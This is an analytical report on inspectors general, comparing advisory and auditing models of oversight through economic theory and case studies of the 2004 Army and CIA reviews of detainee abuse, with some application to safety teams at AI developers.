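By law, the Defense IG is also the Secretary's "principal adviser" on preventing and detecting fraud, waste and abuse. Congress gave other statutory IGs a similar double task, asking them to catch wrongdoing and to make agencies work better. People have argued since the 1980s about which should come first.

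*Inspectors-General, Junkyard Dogs, or Man's Best Friend*, by Mark Moore and Margaret Gates (Russell Sage Foundation, 1986), was the first evaluation of the new offices. Moore and Gates found the central ideas in the IGs' mandate, such as waste and performance, powerful but often imprecise. They also distinguished between the competing goals of detecting fraud, preventing it, and making programmes more efficient. Each goal implies a different relationship with programme managers. An IG who wants to detect fraud may need to withhold information from managers. To prevent fraud, the IG needs managers to share unfinished plans and admit weaknesses, which they are unlikely to do with someone who might investigate them the following month.

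In *Monitoring Government* (1993), Paul Light, a scholar of public administration, contrasted compliance, which means finding people who broke the rules and correcting or punishing them, with capacity, which means giving an agency the staff, systems and programme designs it needs to do its job properly. If a benefits office keeps paying the wrong people, a compliance review finds the bad payments and the clerk who approved them, while building capacity might mean replacing the clerk's computer system. Light used the history of the Inspector General Act and what inspectors general themselves reported to argue that they had concentrated on compliance, largely because it produces quick results that politicians can count and take credit for.

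The council of inspectors general (IGs) credited 73 offices with about $71.1 billion in "monetary accomplishments" for the 2024 financial year. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) observes that people have mostly judged IGs by arrests, indictments and money saved or recovered. These totals are useful, but they cannot show whether an agency has become better at its job. IG offices also review one another, but these reviews check whether an office followed professional standards. The Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, complains that they do not assess whether the office's work did any good.

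Managers make a harsher version of this criticism. Bob Stone, who had worked on Vice President Al Gore's campaign to reform the federal government, called IGs "junkyard dogs" and the 1978 Act "fatally flawed". In Government Executive's *Agency watchdogs need to be watched, critics say* (2003), Stone argued that IGs lack the expertise to second-guess the professionals who run programmes. His argument deserves attention even though he might be expected to defend those professionals, because an IG who misunderstands a programme can waste a lot of its managers' time, and the managers have no power to stop the audit.

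The usual objection to an IG helping management is that the IG will eventually have to judge the results of that help. The danger has grown since the Covid-19 pandemic, when fraud in relief programmes led officials to want IGs involved earlier. Both the Biden administration and the second Trump administration have brought IGs into developing anti-fraud programmes. The Congressional Research Service warns that IGs may end up auditing procedures that they "had a hand in designing". The ban on operating responsibilities may not prevent this, because helping to design a procedure differs from running it. Any loss of independence would also be hard to spot from outside, since GAO has described independence as largely "a state of mind of the auditor".

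Eichenthal and colleagues, one of whom is New York State's inspector general, suggest making IGs more independent through fixed terms, removal only for cause and stronger budget protection. They also want to make IGs more useful by having them pay more attention to whether government achieves its aims. These proposals are compatible as long as the IG continues to audit. In the 2018 Job Corps audit, for example, the IG examined whether trainees found suitable work, and could assess that result without helping to run the programme.

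## When does a leader tell an adviser what an auditor would not hear?

A statutory IG can demand an agency's records, but the head of the agency may have worries that nobody has written down, such as a suspicion that a new payment system will fail or a troubling story heard from a deputy over lunch. An IG who does not know of a worry cannot ask about it, so the head has to choose to mention it. The head will probably first consider what the IG could do with the information. An overseer with more power to act on bad news may therefore hear less of it. Economists have studied this trade-off between candour and power mainly in companies, where the board of directors both advises and monitors the chief executive.

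### The friendly board

Adams and Ferreira (2005) built a mathematical model of a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, which The Journal of Finance published in 2007. They assumed that the chief executive dislikes losing control of decisions to the board but likes advice, because it improves a decision without taking it away. They also assumed that the board does both jobs better when it knows more about the company, and that it depends on the chief executive for much of that knowledge.

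Suppose a company is deciding which new business to enter. The chief executive learns which options are realistic and chooses whether to tell the board, which sometimes already knows. The board then studies the options and decides how hard to push for control of the decision. If it gains control, it picks the best option for shareholders. If it fails, it can only advise the chief executive, who makes the choice and leans towards a personal favourite. In this model, a board is more independent when its directors find it easier to confront the chief executive. Directors who also work for the company find it very hard, because the chief executive can affect their careers.

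Information makes any board keener to take over. A poorly informed board can correct the chief executive's bias, but it still has to guess which option is best. A well-informed board can pick the best option, so it has more to gain from taking control. By sharing information, the chief executive gets better advice but runs a greater risk of losing the decision, and that risk grows with the board's independence. The chief executive shares the information only if

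V₀ − V ≥ I × V × (b − V)

Here I is the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is the value the chief executive places on control. V₀ is the chief executive's uncertainty about the best option without advice, and V is the smaller uncertainty left after good advice. The left side is therefore the benefit of advice. On the right, I × V is the increase in the chance of losing control, and b − V is the chief executive's net loss if that happens, since even an overruled chief executive gains something from a better decision.

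A chief executive who cares enough about control stops sharing information altogether once the board's independence passes a certain level. Shareholders then have to choose between a board just friendly enough for the chief executive to confide in and a fully independent board that the chief executive tells nothing. Adams and Ferreira found that either can be the better choice. The friendly board is better when the chief executive has information that the board is unlikely to get elsewhere. Full independence is better when the board often learns the facts anyway, or when the chief executive cares so much about control that only a very passive board would be told anything. If the chief executive cares little about control, shareholders don't face this choice, because the chief executive tells an independent board everything.

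The model fits inspectors general only loosely, because a board can overrule a chief executive, whereas a statutory IG can only recommend. Still, an agency head who confides in a statutory IG risks publicity and awkward questions, since the IG reports to Congress. An Army commander risks much less by confiding in a command IG, who cannot open a formal investigation without the commander's signature.

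Adams and Ferreira also considered splitting the two jobs between two boards, as some European countries do. In their model, the chief executive always confides in the advisory board, as long as it never passes the information to the supervisory board, which then has to rely mostly on what it finds out for itself. Shareholders do better with two boards when the chief executive cares a great deal about control, and otherwise with a single board, which can use what it hears as an adviser to monitor more effectively.

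Researchers would find it hard to test the central claim directly, because they rarely see what chief executives keep from their boards. Comparing companies can also mislead. In their survey of the research, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2010) warn that a board's membership and its behaviour influence each other. For example, a company in trouble may appoint more independent directors, and its later problems would then make independence look harmful.

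### Advisers who agree with the boss

A leader who confides in a friendly adviser may get little back except agreement. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that this can happen even if the boss wants the truth, when the boss has to judge an employee's work subjectively. As the economics blog Overcoming Bias explains in *Why Yes Men*, the boss has a rough idea of some quantity and asks an employee for a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can judge the employee's effort only by comparing the two estimates. The employee then has a reason to find out what the boss thinks instead of studying the problem.

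Suppose a general believes that a tenth of the division's trucks are unfit for use, but the command IG inspects them and finds that three-tenths are. If the IG reports this, the general may suspect a careless inspection. Since the general also writes the IG's performance evaluation, the IG might be tempted to report two-tenths, which would reassure the general about both the trucks and the IG.

In Prendergast's analysis, firms may protect honesty by not tying pay to performance, but employees then have less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can avoid this trade-off by making an employee both work hard and report truthfully. Their result shows that yes-men are not inevitable in theory, but it is less reassuring about an IG whose reward is a few paragraphs in an evaluation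 and a good next posting, because neither works much like a contract.

In Prendergast's model, the boss should hide any opinion until the employee has finished, so that the employee can't copy it. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. They may do so because their own bosses would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed.

A laboratory experiment, *Ingratiation*, tested whether this kind of flattery earns people more money. Participants did a task and gave their opinions on various topics, and another person then divided unequal payments among them. In some versions, participants could change their opinions after learning that person's views. Many did so to agree with that person, and they earned more as a result. Agreeing earned them less when everyone knew that people could change their opinions strategically. It also earned them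 less when the pay of the person dividing the money depended on performance, but it still helped. A leader who will suffer from a wrong answer is therefore partly protected against yes-men.

Weak advisers may also distort their advice to get any of it accepted. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a boss who can reject them all. The adviser sometimes recommends the project that looks better, even when another would be better for both the adviser and the boss. A well-meaning safety team that lacks the power to insist on a proper redesign of a dangerous AI model might recommend a simple filter instead, because it expects the chief executive to reject the redesign and release the model unchanged.

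Changing whom a safety team reports to doesn't necessarily stop it from telling its superiors what they want to hear. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, list the creation of yes-men among the problems that arise when a firm directly monitors its supervisors' decisions. A safety team that answered to the board could learn to please the directors instead of the chief executive.

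### Overseers who cover for the people they watch

An overseer can also side with the people under inspection. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in 1986), Tirole studied organisations with three levels. A worker makes parts, and an engineer checks a sample for faults and reports to the owner. If the engineer and the worker cannot make private deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which removes any reason to lie. If they can trade favours, the worker can reward the engineer for reporting too few faults. When the owner has no other way to judge quality, the engineer's reports become worthless at any salary, and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer.

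These favours are rarely cash, because cash is too easy to trace. Workers can spare their foreman a strike, and defence contractors can hire the officials who once dealt with them. In one of Tirole's examples, a colonel covers for the regiment when reporting to the generals, and the regiment can return the favour by not causing trouble.

An overseer can return a favour without lying, by ceasing to look for wrongdoing. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include this kind of collusion, which is harder to prove than a false report. An IG office that has opened no investigations for years may have a quiet command, inexperienced staff or an understanding with the commander, and its empty files would look the same in each case.

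A safety team at an AI developer could make such deals with different people, depending on whom it answers to. If it works for the chief executive, it may go easy on the engineers whose help it needs every day. If it reports on the chief executive to the board, the chief executive can offer it more staff, computing power and invitations to important meetings, and may expect milder reports in return.

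Tirole expected long relationships to make these deals easier, and suggested rotating supervisors or using outsiders such as consultants and independent auditors. He did not consider outsiders a complete answer, because someone has to monitor the auditors too. His point about long relationships is an argument for the Army's short IG tours, although short tours also give the commander and the IG less time to develop the trust that makes a commander talk.

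Strict rules can also limit deals by leaving the overseer with less to offer. For example, a statutory IG cannot let a friendly agency head hold an urgent report for a month, because such reports have a seven-day deadline.

### A worked example

The example below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. It simplifies the choice that Adams and Ferreira studied, to show how much power an overseer can have before a leader stops sharing information.

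A chief executive knows about a danger in the company's new AI model and is deciding whether to tell the safety team. Once the team knows, the chief executive fixes the danger willingly half the time. In the other half of cases, the team forces a fix with chance p, which measures its power. A pure adviser has a p of 0, and a fully independent team has a p of 1. The team's advice is worth 2 to the chief executive, and a forced fix costs the chief executive 10. On average, then, the team's knowledge is worth

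2 − (0.5 × p × 10) = 2 − 5p

to the chief executive, who tells the team only if p is 0.4 or less.

When the chief executive tells the team, the chance of preventing the danger is 0.5 + 0.5p. More power helps until p reaches 0.4, where the chance is 70%. Above that point, the chief executive hides the danger, and the team has a chance d of finding it alone. The chance of prevention is then d × (0.5 + 0.5p), which is at most d. A fully independent team therefore does better than a team with a p of 0.4 only if it can find more than 70% of the dangers the chief executive hides.

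Now suppose the chief executive pays a penalty, F, if the team discovers a danger that the chief executive had hidden. Telling the team is worth 2 − 5p, and hiding the danger is worth d × (2 − 5p − F). The chief executive tells the team if

5p − 2 ≤ dF / (1 − d)

If d is 0.3 and F is 7, the right side equals 3, which is just enough for the chief executive to tell even a team with full power. The table uses d = 0.3 throughout.

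| Team's power (p) | Without a penalty | Danger prevented | With a penalty of 7 | Danger prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells | 50% | Tells | 50% |
| 0.2 | Tells | 60% | Tells | 60% |
| 0.4 | Tells | 70% | Tells | 70% |
| 0.5 | Hides | 22.5% | Tells | 75% |
| 1 | Hides | 30% | Tells | 100% |

Without a penalty, a small increase in the team's power can be disastrous, because it makes a chief executive who was talking openly start hiding dangers. With the penalty, the team gets both power and the chief executive's candour, even though it is no better at finding hidden dangers. The penalty has to be much larger if the team is bad at finding them. For a fully independent team, the required penalty is 3 when d is 0.5 but 27 when d is 0.1.

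### Where the example could mislead

The example assumes that the chief executive knows about the danger, but often nobody has told them or nobody has looked. The team then has to find the danger itself, and extra power can only help, because there is no confidence to lose. Suppose the chief executive knows about half of all dangers and d is still 0.3. Without a penalty, a team with a p of 0.4 prevents 45.5% of all dangers and a fully independent team prevents 30%. The independent team prevents more if the chief executive knows about fewer than roughly 18% of dangers.

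The penalty for silence is also harder to use when the leader may not have known anything. Adams and Ferreira considered letting the board punish a chief executive for keeping quiet, but left this out of their model because the chief executive may have nothing to report. A fair penalty needs proof that the chief executive knew. If the team could prove this only half the time, the penalty in the example would have to double to 14.

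A chief executive who fears the penalty may also prefer not to learn of a problem. Bénabou (2013) argues in *Groupthink* that wilful blindness in organisations is contagious when it harms others, so a whole management team could end up avoiding the same bad news. A company can make this harder by requiring certain tests of every model, whatever the chief executive believes about it.

Other people in the company usually know about a serious danger too, and they may tell the team. Suppose nine employees know, and each has a separate 10% chance of telling. Combined with the team's own 30% chance of finding the danger, this raises d to about 73%. Full independence is then the better choice even without a penalty. If there is a penalty, it now needs to be only about 1.1. But employees do not make these decisions separately. If all nine saw a colleague lose a promotion for speaking up, they might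 all stay silent.

Employees may also prefer to talk to a team that can act on what they say and keep their names from the chief executive. In that case, independence would raise d, which the example treats as fixed. If a leader confides more in an adviser but the staff confide more in an auditor, the better arrangement depends partly on whether the leader or the staff know more. Adams and Ferreira's model includes a board and a chief executive but no employees, which is probably the largest gap in the case for a friendly overseer.

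The chief executive and the team will also deal with each other again. A team with full power could promise to force a fix in only 40% of disputes, and the chief executive might talk if the team had kept such promises before. The team could also threaten to use its full power from then on if it ever caught the chief executive hiding something. If it carried out that threat, the chief executive would hide everything and lose 3 whenever the team found a danger, or 0.9 per danger on average. A very patient chief executive would rather keep talking as long as 5p − 2 was no more than 0.9, so the team could force a fix in up to 58% of disputes. Prevention would then rise from 70% to 79%.

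A threat to stop giving advice would be much less effective, because when p is above 0.4 the chief executive would be happy to lose the team altogether.

The board might not be able to tell this kind of restraint from the collusion that Tirole described, because in both cases a powerful team and a chief executive who have known each other for years quietly agree not to press certain problems. To tell them apart, the board would need to see which fixes the team had decided not to force, and why.

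Finally, the harm may fall mostly on outsiders. The chief executive in the example willingly fixes half of the dangers, which makes sense if they threaten the company. But a model that helps criminals attack hospitals may harm the hospitals much more than the company. If the chief executive would willingly fix only 10% of such dangers, the team would have to force more fixes, and the chief executive would stop talking once p passed about 0.22. At that point, the team would prevent 30% of the dangers.

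In this example, a team that relies on voluntary disclosure can add at most 20 percentage points to the share of dangers the chief executive would have fixed willingly. That limit is the value of the advice divided by the cost of a forced fix, or 2 divided by 10. The team helps if the chief executive already wants to fix most dangers, but it cannot make up for one who does not. Adams and Ferreira judged boards by their value to shareholders, so their case for friendly boards does not cover harm to the public. For dangers to the public, a fully independent team does better if it can find more than 30% of what the chief executive hides, even without a penalty.

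## What did each kind find when examining the same abuses?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, both kinds of inspector general examined how Americans treated prisoners. The Army's IG, a military IG, inspected the Army's detention of people in Iraq and Afghanistan. The CIA's IG, a statutory IG, reviewed its agency's secret interrogation programme. Both finished in 2004, within eleven weeks of each other. They studied mostly different prisoners, but both had to explain why Americans had mistreated people in their custody. The Army's IG blamed individuals, while the CIA's IG put much more of the blame on headquarters.

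### The Army's inspection

On 10 February 2004 Les Brownlee, the acting Secretary of the Army, directed the Army's IG, Lieutenant General Paul Mikolashek, to assess detainee operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Army criminal investigators were already looking into Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad where guards had photographed themselves abusing prisoners, but the public did not see the photographs until late April. Mikolashek's inspectors visited 16 locations in the two countries and others in the United States. They interviewed or surveyed more than 650 leaders and soldiers and reviewed existing case files up to 9 June. The Army Inspector General's *Detainee Operations Inspection* (2004) did not cover Guantanamo Bay or the military's own prison system, nor did it cover operations by the CIA or the Defense Department's human intelligence service.

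The inspectors counted 94 cases of confirmed or alleged abuse. The Sun Journal reported that there were also 39 deaths, 20 of which were homicides or still under investigation. In one case, a sergeant told soldiers to "rough up" two prisoners. In another, a platoon agreed to make prisoners jump off a bridge into the Tigris. Mikolashek blamed rule-breaking soldiers and a few officers, not the Army's rules and training.

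Brownlee took this conclusion to the Senate Armed Services Committee the day after the report was dated. *Bad Troops, Poor Leaders Responsible for Detainee Abuses* (Gilmore, 2004) recounts that Army leaders attributed the cases to a few "bad apples" and a lack of supervision. Democrats on the committee objected at once, because Mikolashek's own report described gaps in training and inconsistencies in doctrine, the Army's official guidance on how to operate. The leaders' explanation and the report's findings could both be true, since a poorly trained soldier may still know that beating a prisoner is wrong. But Mikolashek needed evidence that the poor training had not contributed to the abuses, which a list of soldiers who broke the rules does not provide.

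The Army defended the inspection in *Army Inspector General Inspection Report on Detainee Operations*, a web page that accompanied the report. It said that Mikolashek's inspectors were looking for the root causes of problems across the Army, not investigating particular incidents, and that they left units anonymous to protect their sources, as Army inspections normally do. This answers the complaint that Mikolashek named no culprits, but it is a poor answer to the senators, who were asking about the systemic faults that an inspection is supposed to find.

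### Other Army and Pentagon inquiries

Two more inquiries reported in August 2004, and both put more blame on the people in charge. Neither was the work of an IG.

The first was the Fay-Jones report, an Army investigation of the military intelligence brigade at Abu Ghraib. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the commander in Iraq, had appointed Major General George Fay to investigate the brigade. When it became clear that the inquiry had to examine Sanchez's headquarters, the Army put a four-star general in charge instead and added Lieutenant General Anthony Jones. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Report on Iraqi Prison Torture*, which reproduces the findings, Jones had specific orders to look above the brigade's chain of command. Fay's team conducted more than 170 interviews, and Jones questioned Sanchez.

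Fay and Jones agreed with Mikolashek that a small group of soldiers and civilians committed the worst abuse. They also found that Sanchez and his deputy failed to make sure their staff properly oversaw detention and interrogation. They listed inadequate doctrine and training among the contributing causes, a month after Army leaders told the Senate that neither was responsible.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appointed the second inquiry, a four-member panel led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. The panel concluded that institutional and personal responsibility extended to higher levels. It attributed some of that responsibility to Rumsfeld's own office, whose changing interrogation rules had caused confusion in the field.

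These reports make it harder to explain Mikolashek's conclusion by his place in the chain of command. Fay and Jones were serving Army generals, Schlesinger's panel worked for Rumsfeld, and none of them had a statutory IG's protection. But their assignments differed from his. Jones had orders to look further up the chain of command, whereas Mikolashek had orders to assess an entire system across two countries. An adviser can apparently produce an unwelcome report if the person giving the orders asks a question that could lead to one.

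Mikolashek's successor, Lieutenant General Stanley Green, later investigated the senior officers whom the earlier reports had criticised. In 2005, according to PBS, his office cleared Sanchez, his deputy and his intelligence chief, among others. An IG investigating an individual must decide whether that person broke a particular standard, which is harder to establish than poor leadership. Still, the Army's IG had now twice reached a milder conclusion than other investigators, once in an inspection and once in an investigation.

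### How the CIA's inspector general learned of the programme

In late 2001 the CIA asked a psychologist to study how al-Qaeda members resisted questioning. The capture of Abu Zubaydah, a suspected senior member, in March 2002 sped up the agency's work on an interrogation programme. The CIA's IG had a legal right to the agency's records, but officially learned of the programme only in November 2002, from the head of the agency's operations directorate. By then, interrogators had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, strapping him to a bench and pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he felt he was drowning.

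In January 2003 the same official reported that officers had used unauthorised techniques on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked the IG to investigate. Other employees separately told the IG's office that they feared the work might violate human rights. The IG, John Helgerson, opened a broad review that month. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) covers September 2001 to mid-October 2003.

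This sequence only partly supports the theory that leaders hide things from a powerful overseer. The IG's office went months without knowing about one of the agency's most sensitive programmes. But a senior manager then brought it the worst news, knowing that the IG reported to Congress. The manager may have had little choice, since newly arrived officers had already reported the Nashiri incident to headquarters and word was spreading. The staff who approached the IG on their own show more clearly how an auditor can benefit from giving people a separate way to report.

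Around New Year, a CIA officer with no training as an interrogator racked an unloaded handgun close to Nashiri's head, and revved a power drill while Nashiri stood naked and hooded. Helgerson's office passed the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute in September 2003. The officer said he had taken the idea from a mock execution that colleagues had staged elsewhere a few months earlier. Nobody had reported that one, so he had not thought he needed to report his own.

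Mikolashek might have blamed this man individually, but the CIA Office of Inspector General attributed a string of improvised methods at one site to "the lack of clear guidance" and to the agency's insufficient attention to what was happening there. Until January 2003, headquarters sent out its rules by cable, email or word of mouth and kept no full record of who had received them. Confusion continued at some sites after that. When investigators asked one officer in February 2003 whether his site used cold as a technique, he replied, "How cold is cold? How cold is life threatening?" He had no specific guidance on the subject.

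In its review, the CIA Office of Inspector General found few departures from approved procedures at the sites that held the most important prisoners, with the waterboard as the notable exception. It acknowledged that guidance had improved considerably and that the programme had produced intelligence that led to the capture of other terrorists. It concluded that the effectiveness of particular harsh techniques in producing that intelligence was not easy to measure.

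### Two readings of the same tapes

Interrogators videotaped sessions with Abu Zubaydah, and two sets of CIA employees later checked the tapes. A lawyer from the general counsel's office watched them in November and December 2002 and reported that the interrogators had followed the Justice Department's guidance and that the tapes matched the written record.

Helgerson's staff watched the same tapes in May 2003 and reached a different conclusion. Of the 92 tapes, 12 showed the harsher techniques. The staff counted 83 applications of water, most of them shorter than ten seconds. The Justice Department had approved applying a small amount of water to a cloth in a controlled manner, but the interrogators on the tapes continuously poured large volumes. One of the psychologists conducting the sessions acknowledged the difference and explained that the CIA's version was "for real". The staff also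 compared the tapes with logs and cables and found that 21 hours, including two waterboard sessions, were missing from the tapes.

The agency and the evidence were the same here, so this comparison is much better than the one between the Army and the CIA. A deviation would have embarrassed the lawyer's office because it had obtained the Justice Department's approval. Helgerson's office had no such stake, but it had heard the reports about Nashiri by then, so it had more reason to be suspicious. The two offices may also have disagreed about how large a deviation had to be to matter. In July 2003 the Justice Department told the CIA orally that certain deviations did not matter for the department's legal opinions.

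For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the tapes would be the complete records of a model's safety tests. The team that ran the tests could honestly summarise them as satisfactory, as the lawyer did, and a safety team that received only the summary would have no basis for disagreeing.

### Legal authority and outside approval

The CIA asked for legal advice before using its harsher methods, and on 1 August 2002 the Justice Department advised it that ten techniques would not break the federal law against torture. That opinion relied on what the CIA had told the department, including an assurance that repetition of the techniques "will not be substantial". The CIA's medical office told Helgerson's staff that nobody had consulted it about the risks beforehand. It also thought someone had probably misrepresented the psychologists' expertise with the waterboard, since the version they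 knew from military training was so different from the one they later used.

Helgerson's review noted that the Justice Department's interpretation of the torture law had not considered whether other American laws applied. It warned that the programme "diverges sharply" from the agency's earlier policy and from the rules for the military and the police, and that the agency faced potentially serious legal and political trouble. Helgerson did not declare the programme illegal, and a statutory IG has no power to overrule the Justice Department.

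Several outsiders with the authority to object had already heard about the programme. CIA officials briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees in the autumn of 2002 and twice in 2003, and also briefed senior White House officials. The CIA's general counsel recalled that none of them expressed any concern, but they were relying on the CIA's account. The Attorney General, for instance, approved the repeated use of the waterboard after hearing that interrogators had used it 119 times on one prisoner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. A Justice Department memo of May 2005 gives the IG's count for him as 183. Helgerson's office mainly added a check on the facts that everyone else had taken from the agency.

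### Who read the review, and what changed

The CIA Office of Inspector General sent its *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004) to Brent Scowcroft on 17 May 2004, ten days after the date on the review. Scowcroft chaired the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House panel that looks into possible illegality by intelligence agencies, and had asked for a copy of the review. He later requested the documents behind the review. Helgerson replied in *Letter re Report of Special Review*, suggesting that Scowcroft apply directly to the general counsel for documents from that office. The leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees received the review in June 2004, but most of the committees' members did not receive it until September 2006.

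Some of the improvements came too early for the review to have caused them. George Tenet, the CIA's director, signed the first formal guidelines on confinement and interrogation on 28 January 2003, the same month Helgerson began work. The Nashiri incident and the other reports of trouble could easily have prompted both the guidelines and the review. Helgerson welcomed the guidelines but found they left "substantial room for misinterpretation".

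The finished review had a quicker effect. Within weeks, the Justice Department's new head of legal advice, Jack Goldsmith, advised the CIA against using the waterboard until lawyers had looked at it again, partly because of what Helgerson had found. In June Tenet suspended all the harsher techniques. The CIA resumed most of them that summer but never waterboarded anyone again. The programme did not formally end until President Barack Obama's order in January 2009. Helgerson's office separately investigated the death of an Afghan at a base in Asadabad in June 2003, and a jury convicted a CIA contractor of assault in that case.

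### The Pentagon inspector general's second look

Under pressure from Congress, the Defense Department's statutory IG later reviewed how well the military had investigated its own abuses, and finished on 25 August 2006. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Reviews Detainee Abuse Investigations* quotes the main finding, that the military had not reported, investigated or managed allegations in an "effective, systematic, and timely manner". Reports of abuse by a special operations task force went back to June 2003, but the IG believed that these reports had reached generals and admirals only after the Abu Ghraib scandal broke in the spring of 2004.

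The Pentagon's IG also found that some interrogators in Iraq had borrowed methods from the training that prepares American troops to resist torture. The CIA's psychologists had drawn on the same training. A few undisciplined soldiers cannot fully explain a method that spreads from one organisation to another, so this finding counts against Mikolashek's conclusion.

The Pentagon's IG listed the outside influence of special operations forces and "other government agencies", a common euphemism for the CIA, among the reasons for the failures in Iraq. Neither of the 2004 reviews was well placed to notice this influence. Mikolashek's inspectors had not examined CIA operations. Helgerson's review left out interrogations that the CIA conducted jointly with the military, and CIA Office of Inspector General (2004) told Scowcroft that it did not cover investigations into the deaths of two prisoners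 in Iraq. Each review stayed largely within its own organisation, but some of the worst treatment happened where the two organisations worked together. An AI developer could leave a similar gap in its oversight of a model that it trains or tests with a partner.

### The CIA before and after 1989

The CIA once had an IG much more like the Army's, whom the agency's director chose and could dismiss at will. That IG investigated the CIA's role in the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. In 1987 the congressional committees investigating the affair concluded that the IG's office seemed to have lacked the staff, resources or tenacity to discover key facts that other investigators had found. They recommended a statutory IG confirmed by the Senate, and Congress created one in 1989. The CIA's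 director can still block a review to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

The new office soon showed that it could criticise senior people. In 1994 it reported on the CIA's failure to catch Aldrich Ames, an officer who had sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, and held 23 current and former officials responsible. The director reprimanded 11 of them and dismissed nobody. Helgerson's review followed ten years later.

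The old office was not always timid, so the improvement may be less clear than it looks. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, the old office investigated two CIA officers in 1984 over interrogations and a death. The agency then sent officials to stations abroad to explain its policy on interrogation and human rights. An IG who worked entirely for the director had therefore changed how the agency handled the same kind of abuse, at least for a time.

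The Iran-Contra comparison is also harsh on the old office because the congressional committees could compel testimony from the White House and grant witnesses immunity, powers that even a statutory IG lacks. Comparing the pre-1989 office with its successor on ordinary cases would be more useful, but most of those reports remain secret. The evidence favours the statutory IG, but it consists largely of one notorious failure and a few later successes.

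### Secrecy, hindsight and the choice of inspector

Publicity may explain some of the difference between the Army's IG and the CIA's. When Mikolashek finished, the Abu Ghraib photographs had been on television for almost three months, and Army leaders planned to present his conclusions in the Senate. They made an "exception to policy" to release the unclassified part of the report, which then appeared on the Army's website. Helgerson wrote a top secret document for a few readers, most of whom already knew about the programme, and it is easier to be blunt with such an audience.

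The public therefore saw the adviser's report within days but waited years for the auditor's. A readable version of Helgerson's review for the CIA came out on 24 August 2009, and a fuller one followed in 2016. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had sued for documents that it collected in *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2009), dated the same day as the first release. The Pentagon IG's report was originally secret and took about nine months to appear, with passages missing. *Pentagon Does a Poor Job Investigating Detainee Abuse* (2007), published by Harper's, accused officials of classifying material to avoid embarrassment and to hide official approval of torture. Reporting to Congress did not prevent these delays and omissions, because a statutory IG's findings are also subject to classification.

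The Pentagon's IG had the benefit of hindsight, with two more years and earlier investigations to draw on. Hindsight does not explain the contrast between the CIA and Army IGs, since Helgerson, at the CIA, finished first. Differences between the two agencies might explain it. The CIA had a small programme with written legal advice, a cable for almost every session and some videotapes, so a determined reviewer could compare what headquarters had approved with what interrogators did. The Army held many thousands of people, often in improvised camps, and much of the abuse left no record.

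With so few cases, it is also hard to tell whether a result came from the office or from the person holding it. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* counts the CIA review among the important IG reports of recent decades, but argues that IGs have depended on a culture of independence that goes beyond the law, and on Congress to defend it. The Defense Department's IG in 2026, Platte Moring, froze a staff proposal to evaluate military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Moring wanted to consult the department's leaders first, though the law did not require it, and worried that the review could become "highly political".

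## What happens when the leader is the one under suspicion?

A military or statutory inspector general (IG) is in the weakest position when the evidence points at the official who receives the IG's reports. At a House subcommittee hearing on 15 April 2021, the chair, Jackie Speier, asked how a military IG who serves as a commander's "eyes and ears" could stay impartial about allegations in that commander's own command. Two outside witnesses doubted that this was possible, while the IGs of the four services insisted that it was (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Inspector General and the Services Inspectors General*, 2022).

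### The evidence against command IGs

Gordon Heddell, the Pentagon's statutory IG from 2008 to 2011, thought the Army's rulebook for IGs implied "a reverence for the commander" that no inspector should have. He objected that, as he read the rules, a command IG who found a possible crime had to report it to the commander, who decided whether to call in criminal investigators. He also objected that the IG had to ask for legal advice without knowing whether the lawyer's loyalty was to the commander, and that the rules encouraged the IG to share observations informally, with nothing in writing. Informality may help a commander speak freely, but if the commander is the suspect, an informal comment warns the commander and leaves no record that anyone raised the matter.

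Heddell wanted command IGs to report serious problems straight to the IG of their service and to have their own lawyers. He also wanted them to make a career of inspecting instead of serving one short tour.

According to Mandy Smithberger of the Project on Government Oversight, people who call the hotline of the Pentagon's statutory IG to get around their command discover that it has sent their complaint to a service or command IG. She said this can feel like "being thrown into the lion's den". The Pentagon's IG has little choice about many of these referrals because it is short of staff. It had one employee for roughly every 1,700 people in the department, while the IGs of other large agencies had one for every 50 to 200.

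Speier said that since 2012 the Pentagon and service IGs had confirmed only 273 of more than 8,000 complaints of reprisal against whistleblowers, or about 3%. Smithberger cited a 2019 news story that found only one of 350 officials who had retaliated lost their job. Sean O'Donnell, the Pentagon's acting IG, replied that many complaints lacked enough evidence to meet the legal standard, and that mediation had settled others. Either weak complaints or weak investigations could explain the 3%, since both would produce a low figure. The law also makes these cases harder for service members than for civilians. According to Smithberger, a service member has to show that nothing else reasonably explains the punishment, whereas a civilian's agency has to justify it.

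The subcommittee's main example was Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. An IG from Forces Command, a higher headquarters, inspected the base's programme against sexual harassment and assault and found little wrong. An independent committee set up by the Secretary of the Army then found the programme structurally flawed and made 70 recommendations. Lieutenant General Leslie Smith, the Army's IG, conceded that the inspection had not covered enough people or the right mix of men and women, but the IG responsible for it kept the job.

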